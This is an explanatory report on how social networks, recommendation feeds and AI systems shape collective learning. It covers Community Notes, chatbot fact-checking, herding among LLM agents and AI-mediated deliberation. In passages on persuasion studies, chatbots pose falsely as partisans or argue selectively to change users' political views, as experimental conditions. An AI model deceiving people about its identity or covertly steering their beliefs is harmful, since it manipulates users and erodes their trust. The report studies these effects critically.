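People can preserve a rival theory without disagreeing with each other if each keeps both theories in mind. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated such researchers, whom they call pluralists. For each theory, a pluralist holds a set of predictions and a separate degree of support for the theory itself. A monist has only one set of predictions and adjusts it as evidence arrives.

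The simulations used a simplified version of an 18th-century dispute about burning. One theory held that a burning solid releases a substance called phlogiston and should lose mass, while the other held that it takes up oxygen and should gain mass. Sixteen fully connected pluralists first saw evidence of lost mass and came to favour phlogiston. After the evidence changed to gained mass, they were uncertain for a time and then switched to oxygen.

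In another simulation, half the pluralists observed only changes in mass and half observed only how much gas the fire took up. When they shared only their predictions, the gas observers continued to favour phlogiston. When they also shared their support for each theory, both groups favoured oxygen. Knowing what a colleague's theory predicts therefore does not show how well it has done.

These simulations suggest one way for a well-connected group to recover from a mistake, as long as someone keeps producing evidence that could distinguish the theories. They don't test Zollman's result, because the evidence arrives whichever theory people favour, so nobody can end the inquiry by giving up on a theory.

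### Does AI act like extra links?

A chatbot that reads every published result and answers every researcher has some of the same effects as a complete network. In the ring of four, it would have told D about C's disappointing result, and she would have given up like the others. A chatbot that reported only the majority view would be worse, because D couldn't see how little evidence supported it.

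AI can also make the problem easier. If it helps each researcher run larger trials, misleading results become rarer and the advantage of a sparse network disappears. It can also suggest options nobody has tried, which extra links between people would not do. Comparing AI to extra links therefore works better for an AI that summarises what people already think than for one that helps them run tests.

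*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews research on groups of people and groups of AI agents. Densely connected groups of people do best on easy problems, while sparser ones do better on hard ones. Some work on AI agents also finds that moderately sparse networks work best. Groups whose members first explore alone and then gradually add links can beat groups with any fixed network. A researcher who forms her own hypothesis before consulting a chatbot may therefore add more to the group than one who consults it first, though most of this evidence comes from groups without a chatbot.

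### When AI makes ideas more alike

Several studies have measured whether people who use AI produce more similar work. In the best-known one, published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories, some of whom could see story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated that group's stories as more creative on average, but the stories were also more alike. Similarity rose by about 11% of the range among unaided stories when writers could see one AI idea, and by about 9% when they could see up to five.

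The effect depends on the AI and on how people use it. In a 2023 experiment, Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found that essays written with InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, were more alike than essays written without help, but essays written with the original GPT-3 were not. The text people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so the similarity came from the text InstructGPT added.

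In a 2024 study by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues, more than 800 people suggested unusual uses for everyday objects after seeing examples from earlier participants, an AI, or both. Groups that saw many AI examples produced more varied ideas, though the individual ideas were no more creative.

Stories and unusual uses for objects have no correct answer, so these experiments can't show whether a population stops testing a better theory. A study of 41.3 million scientific papers by Qianyue Hao and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026, comes closer to testing this. Scientists who used AI methods published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI use was associated with a 4.6% narrower range of topics. The study covers decades of machine learning as well as recent chatbots, and scientists may choose AI methods because their topic already has plenty of data. AI may also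 have increased the number of tests on the topics scientists still studied, since those who used it published so many more papers.

### Several models instead of one

If people rely on AI for ideas, variety among AI systems could replace some of the variety lost among people. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) tested whether several models trained on each other's output degrade less than a single model.

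The researchers divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. Each copy trained on its share and then wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among the copies for the next round. They repeated this for ten rounds and measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

A single model did best at first because it had all the original text to learn from, but it then deteriorated quickly. Sixteen models started badly and improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, four models did best in both of the model families tested. The best number of models rose with the number of rounds and was still rising when the researchers extended one experiment to 20 rounds. Several models still did better than one when the researchers replaced a tenth of the generated text with real text in each round.

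The experiment doesn't show that the world needs four AI companies, because its models were thousands of times smaller than commercial ones and it measured how well they predicted text, not whether their claims were true. With 16 models, each one also trained on only a sixteenth as much generated text per round, which may itself have slowed the decline. Commercial models share many of their errors, so four of them may provide less variety than the four in the experiment.

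### Variety in feeds

In *Modest Algorithmic Mediation can Maximize Topical Diversity in Hybrid Human-AI Systems*, Wang and Chang (2026) looked for the best mix of recommended content and content from a user's own network. In their model, an algorithm that matches content to people's past interests supplies a share ρ of what they see, and the accounts they follow supply the rest. The table shows how varied the topics of people's reposts were, on a scale from 0 to 1, in simulations using real posts by members of the US Congress.

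| Share chosen by the algorithm (ρ) | Average variety of topics |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 |
| 12% | 0.61 |
| 35% | 0.57 |
| 100% | 0.36 |

A little algorithmic recommendation helps because it shows people topics that the accounts they follow neglect, but more of it gives them mostly what they already liked. In Wang and Chang's simulations, an algorithm that supplied more than 35% of what users saw was worse for diversity than no algorithm. Yet they estimate that Twitter's algorithm supplied about half of what users saw in 2018, and they describe this as still good for diversity.

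The variety of topics that real users reposted rose between 2014 and 2018, but the average number of reposts per user also rose, from 13 to 43. People who repost more will touch on more topics even if their interests stay the same. By the paper's approximation, this alone could account for roughly the whole rise in variety. Variety of topics also differs from disagreement about an answer, since someone can read about 20 policy areas and hear only one side in each.

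### Herds of AI agents

AI agents increasingly choose among options that other agents have already rated, as people do when they look at download counts. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues studied the effects of this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), using agents based on 13 language models. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people in separate online "worlds" chose among unfamiliar songs.

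Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each language model, 1,440 agents did this with no information about the other agents. In each of 16 worlds, 720 more agents acted in turn and could see how many recommendations each song already had. In half of these worlds, the most recommended songs also appeared at the top of the list.

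Small early leads started the cascades. For all 13 models, when agents saw a list sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents who chose independently did. With unsorted lists, this was true for 12 of the models.

Songs have no correct ranking, so a cascade counted as going wrong in this experiment if its result differed from what agents based on the same model recommended independently. Visible counts caused a significant difference for every model. On average, the difference was about nine times as large as in Music Lab when lists were unsorted and four times as large when they were sorted. Songs with more independent appeal still tended to do better, so the agents didn't ignore quality altogether.

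Human cascades usually corrected themselves. In 15 of Music Lab's 16 worlds with visible counts, the second half of people's choices matched the independent ranking better than the first half did. With agents, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and with sorted lists the average change was close to zero. Correction depends on how strong independent preferences are relative to the pull of the counts. The agents' worlds ended after 720 agents, so some might have corrected themselves later.

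More capable models herded less. With sorted lists, GPT-5 departed from its independent choices about as much as people did from theirs, while the small model Gemma 3 4B did so more than eight times as much. Letting agents examine 12 songs instead of four also reduced herding, but making their answers less random did not. The comparison with people is rough because people, unlike the agents, listened to the music and chose how many songs to try. Newer models will probably herd less on a task this simple, but Hashemi and colleagues found that models that herded less didn't reliably correct themselves.

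An assessor may be able to predict such cascades without simulating a whole population. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that one agent's responses can predict how far a post will spread through a network of such agents. The prediction works only if the researcher measures how the agent's response changes with the number of contacts it sees sharing the post. Most evaluations test an agent without this social information, so they would miss the effect.

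### Useful variety or lasting polarization?

Disagreement can last without helping anyone learn. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026), groups of 16 AI agents tried to agree on a letter of the alphabet. Groups with more centralised or clustered networks kept more competing letters, and a longer memory made these groups settle into this division sooner. No letter was better than another, so the disagreement could not help the agents find a better answer.

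Zollman's survey describes how people can also become polarized on questions that have an answer. In several quite different models, this happens because communities form whose members trust each other and distrust outsiders. Each side may go on testing its own answer, but the other side disregards the results.

The example of the four researchers shows how to tell the two situations apart. After the first round in the ring, D is 56% sure that the new treatment is better and A is 18% sure. Suppose D keeps testing the new treatment and publishes her results.

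| Encouraging results minus discouraging ones | D's belief | A's belief, if A trusts D's results | A's belief, if A ignores them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 74% | 33% | 18% |
| 4 | 87% | 53% | 18% |
| 8 | 97% | 85% | 18% |

Even with full trust, the gap between the two researchers first widens from 38 percentage points to 41, then shrinks to 12. An assessor who measured it only at the start and shortly afterwards could mistake useful disagreement for polarization. Comparing their odds is a better guide, because D's odds stay 5.9 times as high as A's if both accept the same new evidence, but become about 150 times as high if A ignores it.

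An assessor can ask people on both sides for their beliefs before and after an important result and check whether both sides' odds move by a similar factor. If only one side moves, the assessor can then find out whether the other side never saw the result, saw it but distrusted the source, or had a good reason to doubt the method. The assessor should also count how many people are still testing each answer, because a camp that argues for a treatment but publishes no results prolongs the disagreement without helping to settle it.

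## Choosing a repair for the condition that fails

A repair can fix one condition and damage another. For example, removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds left people knowing less about the news, and cutting links between scientists slows the spread of good results. An assessor should therefore find out which condition is failing before choosing a repair, and keep checking the others afterwards.

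| Sign of failure | Repair | Evidence for it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People run fewer new tests or report less from the scene | Pay for the evidence directly, or limit the precision of AI advice | Theory | Money, or worse advice today |
| The feed favours one side's evidence | Rerank the feed | Experiments on attitudes, models of accuracy | May remove useful news |
| False posts spread uncorrected | Crowd-written notes | Field data on sharing, surveys on belief | Slow, and misses some contentious truths |
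| A chatbot misstates or omits evidence | Display its sources, or have a second chatbot argue the other side | Small trials | More reading, which many people skip |
| People take selected evidence for a fair sample | Warnings | Trials on political attitudes | People may discount accurate answers too |
| One source's errors reach nearly everyone | Several independent models, or fresh evidence for that source | Tests of model panels, theory | Models share errors |
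| An AI's mistakes return to it as evidence | Slower updating, or local aggregators | Theory | Slower to take in real news |
| Nobody tests the rival answer | Pay someone to test it | Simulations | Some people use the worse option meanwhile |

### How a bridging algorithm picks notes

Community Notes is a programme on X in which volunteers write short notes under posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. At first, X displayed a note if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful, so a large political camp could push through notes that only its own members liked. In February 2022 the platform switched to a bridging algorithm, which looks for notes that people who usually disagree rate as helpful. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), named after the programme's original title, describes how the algorithm works.

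1. Each rating becomes a number: 1 for "helpful", 0 for "not helpful" and, in later versions, 0.5 for "somewhat helpful".
2. The algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives note n as μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ. Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, iᵤ is how lenient the user is, and fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the user and the note.
3. It chooses the values that best fit all the ratings at once. Nobody has to state their politics, because the algorithm infers viewpoints from who has agreed with whom.
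4. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's score. It measures how helpful people find the note beyond what their leniency and viewpoint explain. X displays the note if the score reaches 0.40.

Suppose 80 left-wing users (viewpoint −1) and 20 right-wing users (viewpoint +1) rate two notes, and μ + iᵤ is 0.3 for everyone.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing users who find it helpful | 100% | 75% |
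| Right-wing users who find it helpful | 25% | 75% |
| All users who find it helpful | 85% | 75% |
| Result under the 84% rule | Displayed | Hidden |
| Bridging score | 0.325 | 0.45 |
| Result under bridging | Hidden | Displayed |

For Note A, the best fit satisfies 0.3 + iₙ − fₙ = 1 and 0.3 + iₙ + fₙ = 0.25, which gives a score of 0.325. The score depends on the midpoint between the two sides' approval, so having four times as many raters doesn't help the left here. The real algorithm also pulls every score towards zero, which keeps notes with few ratings hidden.

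A simpler bridging rule ranks each statement by its approval in the group that likes it least, so Note A would score 25% and Note B 75%. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project that used both kinds of rule with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders.

Neither rule tests whether a statement is true. Both sides can share a mistake, and one side can reject a correct note. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the programme across languages, warns that bridging may neglect verifiable claims that people still dispute. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X's algorithm also places everyone on a single line between two viewpoints. If raters are divided by country as well as by party, the algorithm could count support from one country as broad agreement.

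Even so, the notes it selects seem to inform people. In survey experiments by Wojcik and colleagues, people who saw these notes were less likely to agree with the misleading claims. The effect was about as large as in recent studies of journalists' fact-checks. It is less certain that bridging picks better notes than the old rule did. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) had ten independent evaluators judge 160 notes from before and after the switch. The later notes scored higher on average, but chance could explain the difference.

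### Sharing, delay and coverage

Two of the main studies found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. However, *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out that one research team first estimated a 61% reduction but later found no effect on engagement with misinformation.

Even an effective note prevents few reposts if it appears late. Bertani and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours between a post and its displayed note, while half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours. If the rate of sharing keeps halving every six hours, only about 5% of reposts are still to come after 26 hours. A note that cuts later sharing by 46% would then prevent about 2% of all reposts if it appeared after 26 hours, 23% after six hours and 41% after one. A few very late notes can raise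 the average delay, and some notes appear much sooner.

Most misleading posts never get a visible note. Only about 13% of posts that someone had written a note for displayed one.

### When a reward for agreement reduces independence

In September 2022, X tried to improve the quality of ratings by scoring volunteers on whether their ratings matched a note's final result. New volunteers had to reach a minimum score before they could write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters in the minority camp then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained in it moved closer to the majority. Established raters shifted more than newcomers did, which suggests that raters were changing their ratings to protect their scores.

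The new rule may not explain the whole change. Bertani and colleagues found that the two camps had been drawing closer since March 2022, six months before X introduced the rule. But the incentive is bad for learning, because someone who rates a note by guessing what others will say adds no independent evidence, and bridging works only if the disagreements are real.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose judgments are consistent after the algorithm adjusts for their viewpoint, even if they often disagree with the majority. On past data, this approach predicted ratings better than X's method.

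### What changed when AI began writing notes

In September 2025, X began letting AI systems propose notes, but human raters still decided which ones to display. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes. The advantage was similar among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones.

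Notes that raters find more helpful aren't necessarily more accurate. Raters praised the AI notes' sources and neutral language, but those who criticised a note were about as likely to call it incorrect if an AI wrote it as if a person did. They were more likely to call AI notes unnecessary (37%, against 26% for human notes), often because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion.

The think tank R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers all AI writers up to March 2026, found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. Once written, AI notes took about as long as human notes to get a verdict, with medians of 6.0 and 6.3 hours.

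By June 2026 a single system, the Community Writer, supplied 52% of the displayed notes while needing only 22% of all ratings. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run Community Notes for X, describe the system in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. It needs fewer ratings because it avoids posts unlikely to earn a displayed note and withdraws notes that start badly. Between September 2025 and September 2026 the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86%. Of the posts with a displayed note in June, 42% had notes only from AI, so AI seems to have extended coverage as well as competed with human writers.

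The same success puts two other conditions at risk. If one system writes half the notes, its errors can reach far more people than any volunteer's could. Indicator, a news outlet, objects that power over the notes is passing to a small group of people who run bots. X also trained one of the system's models on notes that people had found helpful, so the system learns from the judgments of raters who have been reading its earlier notes. Human raters can still catch its errors, but only if they check the sources instead of just rewarding a style they like.

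Community Notes is now short of raters. More than half of the notes without a verdict have fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum for display. Since February 2026, X has also offered notes that an AI drafts and volunteers help revise. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that the volunteers' feedback made these notes more helpful, especially when it challenged the draft's main claim. But X displayed them less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone, largely because too few people rated them.

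### Asking a chatbot to check a post

Many users skip the notes and ask a chatbot. In *Fact-check?* (2026), Thomas Renault and colleagues counted about 1.56 million English requests to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity to check claims on X between February and September 2025. On 188 posts that three professional fact-checkers also rated, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (57.9% and 59.3% of the time). But when experts disagree this often, agreement with one of them is weak evidence of being right.

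In a survey experiment they reported in 2025, Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand also tested how the chatbots' fact-checks affected people's beliefs. Beliefs became more accurate after people read the fact-checks, by about as much as in studies of professional fact-checks. But when people knew that a check came from Grok, their reactions split along party lines.

A chatbot replies in seconds, so it can avoid the delay that weakens notes, but its reply may not reach the people who saw the false post. *Asking Grok* (2026), an analysis of 169,137 exchanges, found that the replies often had small audiences and that the posts people asked about overlapped little with those that received notes. Grok's users also leaned Republican and Perplexity's leaned Democratic, so members of the two parties may be checking claims with different chatbots.

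One way to make a chatbot's argument easier to judge is to have another chatbot oppose it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement on unfamiliar scientific topics. The share who chose correctly rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate between two copies of the same model. Accuracy didn't improve in a comparison group, where a single AI argued for one statement, which was false half the time. Debate readers were still wrong about two times in five, but the gain is notable because both sides argued equally hard. The researchers also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, but chance could easily explain that result.

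### Group statements drafted by AI

In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers presented the "Habermas machine", a system designed to find wording that a divided group can endorse. Members write their opinions on a question. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft. The group then criticises the leading statement, and the system revises it.

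The study involved 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Participants rated the AI's statements above those of human mediators for clarity, informativeness and fairness. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the AI's statements. Groups were less divided afterwards. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their size, while the revised ones gave the minority extra weight.

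The system searches only for a statement that people will endorse, so none of these measures shows whether the statement is accurate. If nine members of a group repeat the same mistaken report and the tenth has run a test, giving the tenth extra weight helps only by luck, because the system weighs opinions and not the evidence behind them. The hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues is better evidence that an AI facilitator can improve accuracy, because its task had a right answer.

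Some critics reject consensus as a goal. Volpe argues that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus, so a machine built to maximise it may work against the free exchange he had in mind. A successor to that machine, *Habermolt* (2026), has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This saves participants the time of reading and replying, but the group could lose evidence, because a representative can't report something its owner never told it.

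Reducing hostility is also a poor substitute for improving accuracy. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Americans talk to a chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of one party. When the chatbot posed as a political opponent but agreed with participants, the gap in their feelings towards the two parties shrank by about 11%. Their own positions hardly changed, and the effect on feelings had disappeared by the follow-up survey at least four weeks later.

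### Warnings and visible sources

Platforms could also help people judge what they read. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to a chatbot instructed to change their views on a political topic. Some first read a short warning that chatbots can be told to persuade and may present one side selectively. The warning cut the change in people's attitudes by 48%, without measurably reducing their trust in AI generally. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for worked about as well as the general warning alone.

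Every chatbot in these experiments was trying to persuade, so the results don't show whether people would also discount an honest one. If they did, a warning could make them doubt true answers too much. Suppose an honest answer should take someone from even odds to 95% sure. If a warning makes her give it half its proper weight as evidence, she ends up only 81% sure. The experiments were also about political attitudes, and the effect on factual beliefs may differ.

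Few people use the sources a chatbot displays, so displaying them may protect readers less than it seems to. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) had 394 people research a controversial topic with a chatbot, using one of five page designs. Participants moved their cursor over sources about 25 times on average when the page showed source details beside or below the answer, and about four or five times when it hid them. In every design, they clicked through to less than one source each on average.

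People who saw the two most visible designs reported learning less than people who saw no sources, unless the answers cited many sources. By the study's estimates, the difference disappears at around 25 citations. Placing sources beside the text also made people agree more with the claims on their topic, regardless of the number of sources, so visible sources can make an answer more persuasive to people who never open them. The study measured how much people thought they had learned without testing them, so it doesn't show whether sources help anyone spot a wrong answer.

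### A town decides whether its water is safe

Suppose a town has eight water zones and considers a zone unsafe if more than 10 taps in 100 exceed the limit for lead. In spring the waterworks switched to a chemical that corrodes old pipes. In the latest tests, 30 taps in 100 exceeded the limit in four zones, and 3 in 100 did in the other four. Yet residents of the four unsafe zones put the chance that their water is unsafe at only 25% on average. Most of them follow a ranked local feed and ask the same chatbot.

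Many people would blame the feed, so the town checks every condition before changing anything.

| Condition | What the town finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence gathered | The laboratory tests 800 taps a month, as many as last year | Good |
| Evidence passed on | 60% of posts about the unsafe zones say the water is unsafe, and so do 57% of those the feed shows | Good (r is about 1.1) |
| Evidence stated | The chatbot says "safe" in all 100 trial questions, whatever the user believes, and correctly quotes last year's report | Faithful to its source, but out of date |
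| Evidence interpreted | Eight in ten residents know which test results would make a zone unsafe | Good |
| Evidence weighted | Each week, residents give 6% weight to the chatbot and 2% to new test results | Failing |
| Evidence fed back | The chatbot cites no pages that repeat its own answers | Good |
| Evidence contested | People who see the new results become more worried, whether or not they trusted the waterworks before | Good |

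The town estimates the weights from how much each source changes residents' answers between surveys. These weights explain the 25%, because the chatbot is a stubborn source and belief in the truth therefore settles at 2/(2 + 6). The town can use the same arithmetic to compare repairs.

| Repair | Where belief in the unsafe zones settles |
|---|---|
| Split the chatbot's influence with a second one that reads the same report | 25% |
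| Warn residents, which halves the weight they give the chatbot | 40% |
| Rerank the feed, which doubles the weight they give new results | 40% |
| Get the new results to the chatbot, which then reports them correctly 90% of the time | 92.5% |

A crowd-written note might never appear. If 90% of the people who distrust the waterworks but only 20% of those who trust it found the note helpful, the note's score in the earlier bridging example would be 0.25, well below the threshold. An AI-drafted group statement could help residents agree on who should pay for new pipes, but it couldn't establish whether the water contains lead.

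The town therefore publishes each month's results by zone, with dates, on a page that the chatbot can search, and asks the developer to make sure the chatbot uses them. Because residents still give the chatbot three times as much weight as the test results they see for themselves, a laboratory error would now reach almost everyone. To guard against that, the town pays a second laboratory to retest 40 taps a month. It also writes immediately to every household in the unsafe zones, because nobody there should have to wait for the chatbot's answers to be updated.

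The letter makes the repair harder to evaluate because it will also change beliefs, and the town can't ethically withhold a lead warning to create a control group. The town can ask the chatbot about every zone each day, record whether the answers match the latest results, and survey residents of all eight zones every month. Belief that the water is unsafe should rise towards 90% in the four unsafe zones and stay low in the others. If it rises in every zone, the town has alarmed residents without improving their knowledge.

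The best test of the repair to the information network comes later, when the waterworks fixes the pipes in one zone and that zone's results fall below the limit. The repair has worked if the chatbot's answer changes within days and residents' beliefs follow over the next few months without another letter.
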